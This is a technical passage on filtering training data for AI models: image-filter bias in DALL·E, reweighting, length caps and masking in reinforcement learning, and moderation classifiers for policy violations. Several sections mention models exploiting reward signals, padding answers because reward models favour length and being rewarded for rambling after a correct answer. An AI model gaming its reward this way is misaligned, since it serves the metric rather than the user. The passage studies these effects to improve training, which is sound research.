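The company trained its own classifiers. For each category, staff wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. They then improved the classifier in two ways. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the classifier had flagged at a very sensitive setting, most of which were harmless. To find violations that the classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions on different splits of the labelled data, noted which violations those versions overlooked, and searched the unlabelled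 images for similar ones.

For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, reasoning that a developer can teach a model something new later but can hardly make it forget what it has learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the policy.

To measure the effect, the team trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content when prompted for it, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

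The classifiers had used only the images, so the team could check this across the whole dataset by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

Here the caption is the prompt and the picture is the response, so this was a response rule. It changed which pictures accompanied a given caption, as in the "a ceo" example, and the word counts show that it also changed the mix of captions.

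But the average shift looks too small to explain that example. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up about 48% of their combined uses afterwards. Either the filter removed far more women from pictures of executives than from pictures in general, or the model amplified a small imbalance in its data, and the published counts aren't enough to tell which.

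### Repairing the mix with weights

If a filter makes some kinds of records too rare, a developer can give the remaining records of those kinds more weight in training. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Multiplying the training error on each dog picture by 2 restores the balance, as if every dog picture appeared twice.

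The selection formula is q = p·k / Z, so weighting each surviving record by Z / k recovers p. In the earlier example, the weight is 0.922 / 0.4, or about 2.3, for contracts and about 0.94 for chats. Cortes and colleagues point out that when records fall into distinct kinds, a developer can estimate k for each kind by dividing the number of surviving records by the number collected.

Counting requires someone to name the kinds in advance. OpenAI avoided this with a method similar to one that Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, had used to correct biased collections of face pictures. The team drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a new classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. The weight for each image was

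w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With equal sampling, this ratio estimates p / q, which equals Z / k. A perfect classifier would give a contract a probability of about 0.70, and 0.70 / 0.30 is again about 2.3.

OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak. It was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that converts images into numerical descriptions. The company was concerned that a stronger classifier might learn the filter's exact rule. Reweighting would then have no effect, because under a fixed rule every surviving image has k = 1 and therefore the same exact weight, Z. A weak classifier can't identify exactly which images the filter would delete, so it responds to broad categories, and images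 in the depleted categories receive larger weights.

When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model's behaviour on the biased examples came much closer to that of the unfiltered model. In the weighted captions, the 14% reduction shrank to 1%, and the 6% reduction became a 1% increase in the word's frequency. Most other words the team checked also moved closer to their original frequency. OpenAI calls these counts a proxy, and they can't show whether women appeared in the same range of settings as before.

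The method also has a flaw that matters for alignment data, because it weights the surviving records to match the unfiltered mix, which includes the defective records. Suppose that half of the deleted contracts and all of the deleted chats were defective, and that every surviving record was good. Contracts would then make up about 7.4% of the good records, but the weights would restore them to 10%. Surviving records that closely resemble the defective ones would also gain influence. A developer who has reviewed a sample of the deleted records can correct for this by weighting to match the mix of good records instead.

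For its next image model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI also had classifiers for prompts and finished images, so it did not rely on the training filter alone. The card doesn't separate the effect of the new filters from that of the other changes. It also reports that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked white, young and female, so removing fewer pictures of women did not by itself produce a balanced model. Even so, a more precise filter has an advantage over reweighting because it keeps the actual records, while reweighting only gives more weight to the records that remain.

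### When no record of a kind survives

Reweighting cannot restore a kind of record that the filter has eliminated. The weight Z / k is undefined because k is zero, and there are no records of that kind left to weight. The proofs that weighting works all exclude this case, because both Zadrozny and Cortes et al. require every kind of record to have some chance of surviving. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* states the same condition for differences between training and test data in general.

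Broad categories can conceal such a loss. If a cap deletes every contract above 5,000 words, a weight of 2.3 on the remaining shorter contracts could restore the "contracts" category to its 10% share. The totals would look right even though the model had seen no long contracts. OpenAI's weak classifier carries the same risk because it treats similar images alike.

Weighting the surviving examples more heavily to make up for the removed ones also becomes unreliable when only a few survive. If 2 of 500 contracts remain, each needs about 250 times its normal weight, and the model may learn the wording of those two documents rather than how to draft a contract. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites work showing that weighting errors can become excessively large when selection is strong.

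Filtering text data can remove some questions entirely, as it did with the mathematics data for *Aryabhata* (2025), a model trained for an Indian engineering entrance exam. The developers sampled four solutions to each question and kept the correct ones. For 31,470 questions, none of the four was correct, so those questions were absent from the fine-tuning data.

The remedy in such cases is to obtain new records. Tong and colleagues kept sampling solutions to hard problems, up to a cap, until each problem had a set number of correct ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 90% of a sample of competition problems at least once when given more than 100 attempts at each. Models fine-tuned on the resulting data outperformed those trained on data collected the usual way. The Aryabhata developers instead used their 31,470 questions in reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a correct solution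 to imitate because a program checks the final answer.

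## Limits on response length

A length limit is the simplest filter based on the response. A script counts tokens and deletes any response that exceeds a set number, regardless of quality. By the selection formula, kinds of record with many long responses then make up a smaller share of the data, and the rest make up a larger one. Developers accept this for three reasons, and each requires a different limit.

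### Why developers limit length

One reason to limit response length is to save memory and computation. Training hardware has to hold a whole record at once, and the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, a study of reinforcement learning for coding models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a limit of 4,000 tokens instead of 6,000 saved 40–50% of the computation. The length filter in *SEER* shortened the final training stage by 30–50%. Deleting an excellent response saves as much as deleting a poor one of the same length.

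Better engineering can sometimes save computing time without deleting long responses. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning, its responses averaged 14,628 tokens but could run to about 32,000. Fixed batches would have wasted up to 54% of the computing time, because finished responses would have waited for the longest one. The team instead started a new response whenever one finished.

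Length limits also catch responses that get stuck repeating themselves. *SEER* tested several open reasoning models on programming problems, and their responses hit a 16,384-token limit 3,298 times. In 2,848 of these cases (86.4%), the same 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. Manual review of the rest found milder loops that this test had missed.

Below the limit, however, length is a much weaker sign of failure. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt one problem 10,000 times. The median length was 9,489 tokens for failed attempts and 8,296 for successful ones, so a cap at 8,296 tokens would have removed half the correct solutions.

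The remaining reason is that raters and reward models may favour length for its own sake. *Data Checklist* measured how well a small language model could predict the preferred response in SHP, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The full text of both comments gave the model 0.117 bits of usable information about the label, and the difference in length alone gave it 0.066 bits. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which paid raters had labelled, the difference in length gave 0.037 bits. Some of this preference for length may be legitimate, since longer comments are often more helpful. But a reward model can learn the shortcut that longer is better, and the model trained with it then pads its answers. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites earlier work in which rewarding a model for length alone worked about as well as using a learned reward model.

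### Four kinds of length rule

- A fixed cap deletes every response above a set number of tokens.
- A percentile rule deletes a set share of the responses, such as the longest 5%.
- A MAD rule deletes every response longer than the median plus c times the median absolute deviation (MAD), where the developer chooses c.
- A ratio rule applies to preference pairs. It deletes a pair if one response is more than, say, twice as long as the other.

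The MAD is the median of the distances between each length and the median length. Suppose seven responses have lengths of 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 400 and 2,000 tokens. The median is 250. The distances from it are 150, 100, 50, 0, 50, 150 and 1,750, and their median is 100. With c = 1, the cut-off is 350 tokens, and the rule deletes two responses. With c = 3, it is 550, and the rule deletes only the longest.

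The table compares this with other rules, and shows what each would do if the 2,000-token response had never been in the data.

| Rule | Cut-off, in tokens | Deleted from the seven | Deleted if the longest were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 512 | 2,000 | none |
| Longest 10%, rounded up to a whole record | varies | 2,000 | 400 |
| Median + 1 × MAD | 350 | 400 and 2,000 | 400 |
| Median + 3 × MAD | 550 | 2,000 | none |
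| Mean + 3 standard deviations | about 2,360 | none | none |

A percentile rule always deletes some records, even from a flawless dataset, and a MAD rule with a small multiple does much the same. A multiple of 1 usually deletes a quarter of the records or more, as in *SEER*, while a multiple of 3 would delete about 2% if lengths followed a bell curve.

The last row shows why a developer might prefer the MAD to the more familiar standard deviation. The 2,000-token response increases both the mean and the standard deviation, which raises the limit meant to exclude it. With seven records, no value can lie three standard deviations above the mean. In a large dataset, it would take many runaway responses to raise the limit enough for them to pass. The MAD cut-off would stay the same even if the longest response had 20,000 tokens.

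A fixed length cap can remove much of a preference dataset. Wang and Xiong started with nearly 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of model answers scored by GPT-4. They kept a pair only if both responses had fewer than 512 tokens, the preferred one had the higher score, and neither contained the word "confidence". About 33,000 pairs remained, but the published total doesn't show how many each rule removed. The rule against "confidence" would also delete a correct explanation of confidence intervals. They trained their reward model on the remaining pairs, then allowed the main model to generate up to 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning, so the reward model had to score responses up to twice as long as any it had compared in training.

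A ratio rule compares the lengths of the two responses in a pair and ignores their absolute length. It keeps two contracts of 6,000 and 5,000 words but removes two answers of 40 and 15 words. It therefore does little to exclude runaway responses or keep examples within memory limits, but it does target the pairs in which length is most likely to predict the label.

### Experiments that removed long or mismatched responses

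The main test of a ratio rule is the *Data Checklist* experiment from the previous section, in which removing SHP pairs with a twofold gap in length almost halved the length of the model's answers. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00017), but part of it may come from training on less data. Training a model on a random sample of the same size would show how much. The researchers ran such a baseline for a different filter but reported none for this one.

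The rule also deletes pairs in which a short answer beat a long one, which are the clearest evidence in a dataset that length is not the same as quality. The model still wrote shorter responses, presumably because longer comments win more often in SHP, so most of the deleted pairs had favoured length.

*SEER* tested how strict a MAD rule can be before it does harm. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematical programming problems and varied the multiple:

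| Multiple of the MAD | Accuracy | Average reasoning length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 1,071 |
| 1.5 | 74.2% | 918 |
| 1 | 73.5% | 878 |
| 0.5 | 72.8% | 836 |

Models trained without a length filter scored between 73.5% and 74.6% and wrote almost 1,200 tokens. Moderate filtering thus shortened the reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy. The decline at stricter settings is plausible but small, given that each score has a sampling error of about one percentage point on the 1,883-problem test. Going from a multiple of 1.5 to 0.5 removed another 82 tokens and lowered the score by 1.4 points, so the strictest rule looks like a poor tradeoff even if part of that drop is noise.

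The complete method samples three solutions to each problem, keeps the shortest correct one and then applies the MAD rule with a multiple of 1. Across four software tasks, it shortened reasoning by an average of 34.6%, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. The number of loops fell from 85 to 23 on the mathematical programming test and from 2,755 to 1,711 on APPS, a harder set of 5,000 programming problems.

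The researchers acknowledge that their filter may exclude difficult problems that need long reasoning. They respond that it removes solutions rather than problems. But the length filter runs after sampling has chosen one solution per problem, so a problem disappears from training if even its shortest correct solution exceeds the cut-off. Average accuracy could hide that loss, as it did with the requested documents in the earlier example.

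Length can also serve as a check on whether a response did what the user asked. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* started from the 6,000 long responses that the *LongWriter* team had released. The researchers first deleted every record whose prompt stated no length, which left 1,748. They then compared the length requested, L, with the length delivered, L′, using this score:

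S = 100 · max(0, 1 − (L′/L − 1)/3) if the response is too long

S = 100 · max(0, 1 − (L/L′ − 1)/2) if it is too short or exact

The filter kept records with a length score of at least 80, which works out to a response between 71% and 160% of the requested length. One prompt asked for a 50,000-word love story about vampires and werewolves, but the response was only 16,199 words long and scored zero. The filter also removed refusals, which are usually far too short. In the end, 666 records remained.

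| Data used to fine-tune Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Length score | Quality score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 85.9 | 67.4 |
| 6,000 unfiltered records and 6,000 general ones | 52.8 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| 6,000 unfiltered records and 180,000 general ones | 64.6 | 79.4 | 72.0 |
| 666 filtered records | 70.4 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| 666 filtered records and about 13,000 general ones | 75.6 | 83.4 | 79.5 |

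Fine-tuning on the filtered data gave better results on both scores than fine-tuning on the unfiltered data, with far fewer records. The length score is weaker evidence because the researchers used the same formula for filtering and testing. The quality score, assigned by GPT-4o, is a more independent check, and it showed that filtering recovered only part of the quality lost in fine-tuning. The runs also differed in the number of passes over the data, and none used 666 records drawn at random.

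Of the 5,334 deleted records, 4,252 had no mismatch and were removed because their prompts didn't specify a length. A model meant to hit a word count would learn little from them, but many would be legitimate outliers in data for general chat, where people often ask for a report without saying how long it should be.

### Experiments that kept the long responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected for long responses instead of capping length. They kept only the 1,000 records with the longest responses from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers from an early OpenAI model, and used them to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, an open model that is now several generations old.

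With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained on all 52,000 records. It also beat a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected and written by hand, winning 46.3% of comparisons and losing 28.3%. With the larger Llama-2-13B as the base model, however, the model trained on LIMA did better until the team had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the long responses.

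Since language models used as judges may favour long answers, Zhao and colleagues looked for signs that length alone explained the wins. LIMA's training examples were more than twice as long as theirs, yet the two models wrote answers of similar length, so length can't easily account for the result against LIMA. They also collected 425 judgements from people told to disregard length, who preferred the new model to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. The instruction may not have removed the bias completely, but the human and automatic judges agreed.

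A quality filter would have deleted most of these records. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of the 1,000 longest responses a score of 3.5 out of 5, and AlpaGasus, a well-known filtered version of Alpaca, kept only records scoring at least 4.5. Yet the model trained on the 1,000 longest records outperformed models trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, so the model-based scores had underrated these unusual but useful responses.

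A minimum length can also do serious damage. Motif Technologies (2025), in *Motif 2.6B Technical Report*, describes removing short records from the SFT data of a small model:

| Lengths kept, in tokens | Average of seven tests | Math500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4,096 | 30.47 | 15.80 | 59.60 |
| 256–4,096 | 30.88 | 20.40 | 59.49 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 24.73 | 9.20 | 50.96 |

The 256-token minimum seems to help slightly, but all of the gain comes from Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and one pair of general-knowledge tests. The average of the six scores other than Math500 falls by about 0.3 points. The 1,024-token minimum lowered every score. It also made the dataset much smaller, and the report gives no baseline for removing records at random, so some of the fall may come from having less data. The company ultimately deleted only records under 24 tokens, which were unlikely to contain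 a complete exchange.

### Why these results fit together

These experiments look inconsistent if they are read as tests of whether long responses are good training data. *SEER* improved a model by removing long responses, Zhao and colleagues improved one by keeping only long responses, and Motif's scores collapsed when the company tried something similar.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "long" meant in each collection. Alpaca's answers were mostly brief, and even its longest thousand averaged less than half the length of LIMA's. Selecting the longest answers therefore probably meant choosing full answers over thin ones. The reasoning in *SEER* ran to thousands of tokens, and many of the longest records contained loops. Both results are consistent with Bayes' rule, as applied earlier to the mixture model, because an extreme length is a sign of a bad record only where bad records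 are common at that length.

The tests also rewarded different things. Zhao and colleagues mainly asked judges which open-ended answer was better, and a fuller answer often is. Motif's tests mostly require one correct option, number or format, which short records train a model to produce. The LongWriter filter looks good on a test of word counts because it selected for word counts. *Data Checklist* counted cutting answer length by almost half as a success, but someone building a tool for drafting contracts would call it a failure.

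In most of this work, models trained on longer responses write longer outputs, though the comparison with LIMA shows that this is only a rough rule. A developer who limits response length to save memory therefore also changes how much the finished model writes, whether or not they intend to.

### Ignoring cut-off responses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers can see how ignoring long responses during training affects a model, because the model keeps writing new responses whose length they can track. The limit applies while the model is writing, so a response that reaches it is left unfinished, usually before it has given an answer.

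In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each problem and a program checks the answers. Each response then receives an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A response cut off by the length limit normally gets a reward of zero, like a wrong answer, even if its reasoning was sound and it needed only another page. DAPO, a method ByteDance researchers published in 2025, has an option to mask cut-off responses by setting their advantage to zero, so that they do not directly affect the update.

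Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem. Four finish with the right answer and four hit the limit. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Advantage of the correct responses | Advantage of the cut-off responses |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | +1 | −1 |
| Compute advantages, then mask them (DAPO) | +1 | 0 |
| Exclude them before computing advantages | 0 | 0 |

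In the last row, the four remaining responses all have the same reward, so there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, argues that masking is a mistake in principle: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." If a model rambles until it hits the limit and training ignores the episode, the training does nothing to discourage rambling. Users will still see such responses after release. Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so masking excludes a larger share of their episodes.

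The blogger kalomaze contrasts masking with DAPO's other tool for long responses, a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit. The penalty gives a short correct answer a higher reward than a long correct one, so it does push the model towards brevity. According to documentation that kalomaze quotes, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, didn't use masking because it overlapped with the penalty. kalomaze disputes that the two overlap.

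The table suggests that DAPO's mask removes the direct pressure against running over the limit but leaves some indirect pressure. The cut-off responses still lower the group's average, so responses that finish correctly get more credit than they otherwise would. Making those correct responses more likely leaves less probability for everything else, including rambling. Only excluding the cut-off responses before the comparison removes both kinds of pressure.

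Experiments from *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) fit this account. When the developers applied the mask before computing advantages, accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but the share of cut-off responses also rose and overall training accuracy fell. When they applied the mask afterwards, or used no mask, overall accuracy kept rising, although accuracy on finished responses dropped sharply in the early steps. Comparing the three setups only by accuracy on finished responses would therefore have favored the one with the worst overall accuracy.

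Whether masking helps also depends on why responses exceed the limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking brought clear gains at 8,000 tokens and much smaller ones at 20,000. At the lower limit, many of the cut-off responses contained reasonable but unfinished work, and masking spared them an undeserved penalty. At the higher limit, most were repetitive or failed to stop, so there were fewer sound responses to protect. Models trained with masking also wrote shorter responses than those trained without it at the 8,000-token limit, but longer ones at 20,000.

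Liu and colleagues' data support masking in a way that kalomaze's argument leaves out. Weaker models sometimes gave the right answer and then rambled until they hit the limit. The checking program found the answer and awarded full marks, which rewarded the rambling. Masking these responses removes that reward. They also found that endless repetition made up a smaller share of cut-off responses after masking. This doesn't prove that loops became rarer, because the share could also have fallen if more non-repeating responses were hitting the limit.

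Li and colleagues tried masking only some of the cut-off responses, chosen at random from those that contained no wrong answer and whose last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them. More masking made responses grow longer faster, and masking 30% of the eligible responses produced growth about as fast as masking every cut-off response. Performance rose quickly and then declined under full masking, but was steadier and ended higher under selective masking. Their complete method beat strong baselines by up to 17.6% in relative terms, but it included two other changes, so masking accounts for only part of the gain.

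As described, the repetition check also catches an exact loop only if the length of the repeated passage in tokens divides evenly into 128. If a response repeats a 50-token passage, its last 128 tokens begin at a different point in the loop from the previous 128, so the two blocks differ and the response passes as non-repeating.

Li and colleagues mask some cut-off responses, but most of the DAPO experiments masked none, according to the documentation that kalomaze quotes. kalomaze suspects that masking contributed to the problems in Open-R1, a Hugging Face project in which rewards rose while test results got worse, but concedes that too many other things varied to prove it. The Skywork comparison is better evidence because it isolates the effect of masking, and it counts more against excluding long responses altogether than against DAPO's milder version.

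A newer method uses the other responses in the group to decide whether length is excessive. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when every response to a problem is correct, and then suppresses only the extremely long ones. If all the shorter attempts succeeded, the extra length was probably unnecessary. The method leaves hard problems, on which some attempts fail, alone. On a set of competition problems, the trained model used 78% fewer tokens than the original model and was more accurate. The method also changed how problems were sampled and how far the model could drift from its starting point, so the length rule may not explain the whole gain.

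### What carries over to fixed datasets

The closest parallel in collected data is a preference pair whose rejected response is a runaway. That pair teaches a reward model to give runaways low scores. Deleting it because one response is too long has the same effect as a mask, because the model never learns that such text is bad and may have to score it during reinforcement learning. A developer worried about loops may therefore want to keep some pairs in which the runaway was rejected.

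Liu and colleagues found that a limit of 8,000 tokens mostly cut off work in progress, while a limit of 20,000 mostly cut off loops. Similarly, a fixed cap that worked on a dataset of last year's shorter responses may start deleting good ones when a newer model writes at greater length.

The comparison does not hold for supervised fine-tuning, which has no equivalent of a negative advantage. Every record in the dataset is an example to imitate, so a runaway response left in the data encourages more runaways. Deleting it removes that encouragement, whereas masking a runaway response in reinforcement learning removes a penalty that would discourage them. The two kinds of filtering can also have opposite effects on length. The *LongWriter* researchers' models wrote less when long SFT responses were removed, while Li and colleagues' models wrote more when more cut-off responses were masked.

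*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) shows how strongly a model can imitate the responses it is trained on. To stop a model from reasoning for too long, its developers collected 10,709 responses, cut the reasoning at 20,000 tokens, and inserted the marker that ends it. They then fine-tuned the model on these records mixed with some of its earlier data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share of responses that ran too long rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. Each record had only one marker to teach the model to stop, and it came after 20,000 tokens of the reasoning the developers wanted to discourage.

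They then kept the long records but excluded the reasoning from the training error, so the model learned only from the closing marker and the end of the response. This also masks data, but only part of each record. The reasoning remained in the context, so the model learned when to stop without learning to write the preceding 20,000 tokens.

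## Removing policy violations

Deciding whether a conversation breaks a policy requires a judgement about what the text means, whereas applying a length limit requires only a token counter. The decision also depends on which policy the developer means, because people in this field use "policy" for three different documents.

### Three documents called a policy

A content policy lists what users may not ask for or post, such as instructions for making a weapon. Annotation guidelines set out how raters should write prompts and compare responses. A behaviour specification describes how the finished model should respond. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model declines, the user has broken the content policy and the model has followed its specification. If the user was a rater paid to provoke the model, they have also followed the annotation guidelines.

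*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audits the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which Anthropic collected partly in this way. For the "helpful" part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and chose the better of two responses. For the "harmless" part, they tried to make the model say something harmful and marked the worse response. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm, hoping for more varied data. Some wrote about violent crime, while others asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

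*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland, describes a behaviour specification called the Swiss AI Charter. The charter's eleven articles include one on refusing harmful requests and another on educating people about professional matters without giving licensed advice. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement with the articles averaged 97.3% among those with an opinion and was lowest, at 92.6%, for the one on professional advice.

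A model learns to refuse harmful requests by training on records that contain them. A developer who applies the users' content policy to the training data will therefore delete many of the records that the behaviour specification requires.

### Violating prompts and violating responses

For instruction data, the prompt and the response need separate decisions:

| | Acceptable response | Violating response |
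|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable prompt** | Ordinary record: keep | Defective: delete, or replace the response |
| **Violating prompt** | Good refusal: keep | Defective: delete, or replace the response |

A policy filter only needs to check the responses, because supervised fine-tuning masks the prompts. A filter that deletes the whole conversation when any message violates the policy also removes good refusals of violating requests. It keeps curt refusals of reasonable questions, because neither the question nor the refusal violates the policy.

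Chehbouni and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much the good refusals matter. They trained three older models, chosen because they had no extensive safety training, on either the helpful part of HH or the whole dataset. Models trained on only the helpful part refused 0.1% to 1.4% of unsafe test prompts, compared with 44% to 63% for those trained on the whole dataset. The helpful part is about 73% of the data, so the other models also had more training data, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

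Preference pairs are harder to filter because they contain a response that the model is not supposed to imitate. Suppose a user asks how to track a former partner's phone. One response refuses, the other gives instructions, and the label favours the refusal. The instructions violate any sensible policy, but the pair is useful because it includes them. A rule that drops a pair when either response violates policy would delete this one, with the same risk for the reward model as deleting pairs in which a runaway response was rejected. The developer should usually keep such a pair, unless the material is illegal to hold, and make sure that nobody reuses the rejected response as instruction data.

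A violation in the preferred response is a different problem, and in HH it is common. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmless part, with one reader for each, and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable: the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information.
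- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

The labels in the last group may all be correct. A reward model can learn from them which of two harmful responses is worse, but not that a refusal would be better than both. However, developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses before running DPO, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, and this step would train the model to imitate the harmful responses in this group. It is therefore sensible to keep these pairs for the preference comparison but leave them out of the fine-tuning.

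A policy filter would not remove the failed responses, since they contain nothing objectionable, but they still seem to have affected the models. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from the GPT-2 model trained on the whole dataset and 0.1% of outputs from the one trained on the helpful part, often in replies that claimed not to understand the question.

### What a moderation classifier measures

Developers usually screen a training set first with a moderation classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. If the score is calibrated, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are violations. The score does not measure severity, so a clear but mild insult can score 0.95 while a serious threat in unfamiliar slang scores 0.4. A developer who wants to treat mild and serious violations differently needs another scale. *Toxicity of the Commons*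 (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for historical texts. Its classifier grades five kinds of content, including racial bias and violence, from 0 to 3.

The developer then picks a threshold and deletes everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The right setting depends on what the two kinds of error cost. If keeping a violation does harm M and losing an acceptable record does harm F, a record with score s is worth deleting when

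s·M > (1 − s)·F, or equivalently s > F / (F + M)

If keeping a violation and losing an acceptable record are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.05 makes sense only if keeping a violation is at least 19 times as harmful.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, to filter C4, a large collection of web pages used for pretraining. Deleting documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and one of 0.05 left 22%. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents. If the scores were calibrated, at least nine in ten of those documents were not toxic.

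That condition may not hold, because calibration on one kind of text does not carry over to another. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier on old books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Training conversations also differ from the comments and web pages used to build many classifiers.

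### When violations are rare

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 collected conversations violate the policy, and that a classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable conversations. It would flag 950 violations and 1,980 acceptable conversations, so about two-thirds of the flagged conversations would be acceptable.

| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
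| Kept | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The filter reduces the share of violations from 1% to about 0.05%, but about 68% of the conversations it removes are acceptable, or about two for every violation.

The false removals are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose that 2,000 of the acceptable conversations are about health, and that the classifier flags 15% of those because they mention drugs, injuries and bodies. The overall rate can still be 2%:

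| Acceptable conversations | Number | Wrongly removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 1,680 | 1.7% |
| All | 99,000 | 1,980 | 2.0% |

If the classifier had treated health conversations like the others, the overall rate would have been 1.7%. Few developers would investigate a difference of 0.3 percentage points. A random test set of 1,000 acceptable conversations would help little, because only about 20 would be about health, and the classifier would wrongly flag about three of them.

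Losing 15% of the health conversations may not matter much by itself, but the losses can also be concentrated within that category. If 400 of the 2,000 conversations concern overdoses and dangerous combinations of medicines, and all 300 false removals are among them, the model loses three-quarters of its examples of how to answer the questions where a good answer matters most.

### Whose text the filters remove

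Researchers have documented such uneven losses mainly for dialects and minority groups, and mostly outside alignment data. Two 2021 studies established the pattern on models that are now very old.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured the resulting models' perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. The first set was in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. The second contained African-American English equivalents of the same tweets, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. The third mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose on all three sets, but more on the last two. With a method that steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets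 and 4.3 on the identity mentions. With no steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and with another steering method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Only one of the four methods, fine-tuning on comments labelled non-toxic, changes the model's training data, and none of these figures comes from that method. Crowdworkers also rated it the least damaging to fluency. The study is relevant here mostly because its explanation applies to any method that relies on toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English misjudge it as toxic, and much real abuse names the group it targets. Classifiers trained on such labels therefore learn to associate both the dialect and the group names with toxicity.

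Welbl and colleagues trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on its three filtered versions, then compared their loss (the average prediction error per token) on text about different groups. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), and filtering raised the loss on those about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering increased the loss most for that group. Filtering also widened the gap between African-American and White-Aligned tweets, which had losses of 5.53 and 4.77 under the unfiltered model.

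The strictest filter left 22% of C4, and the model trained on it performed about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. The researchers did not train a comparison model on a random 22% of C4, so it isn't clear how much of the general decline comes from having less text. But less text alone would not obviously cause the largest decline in the easiest group.

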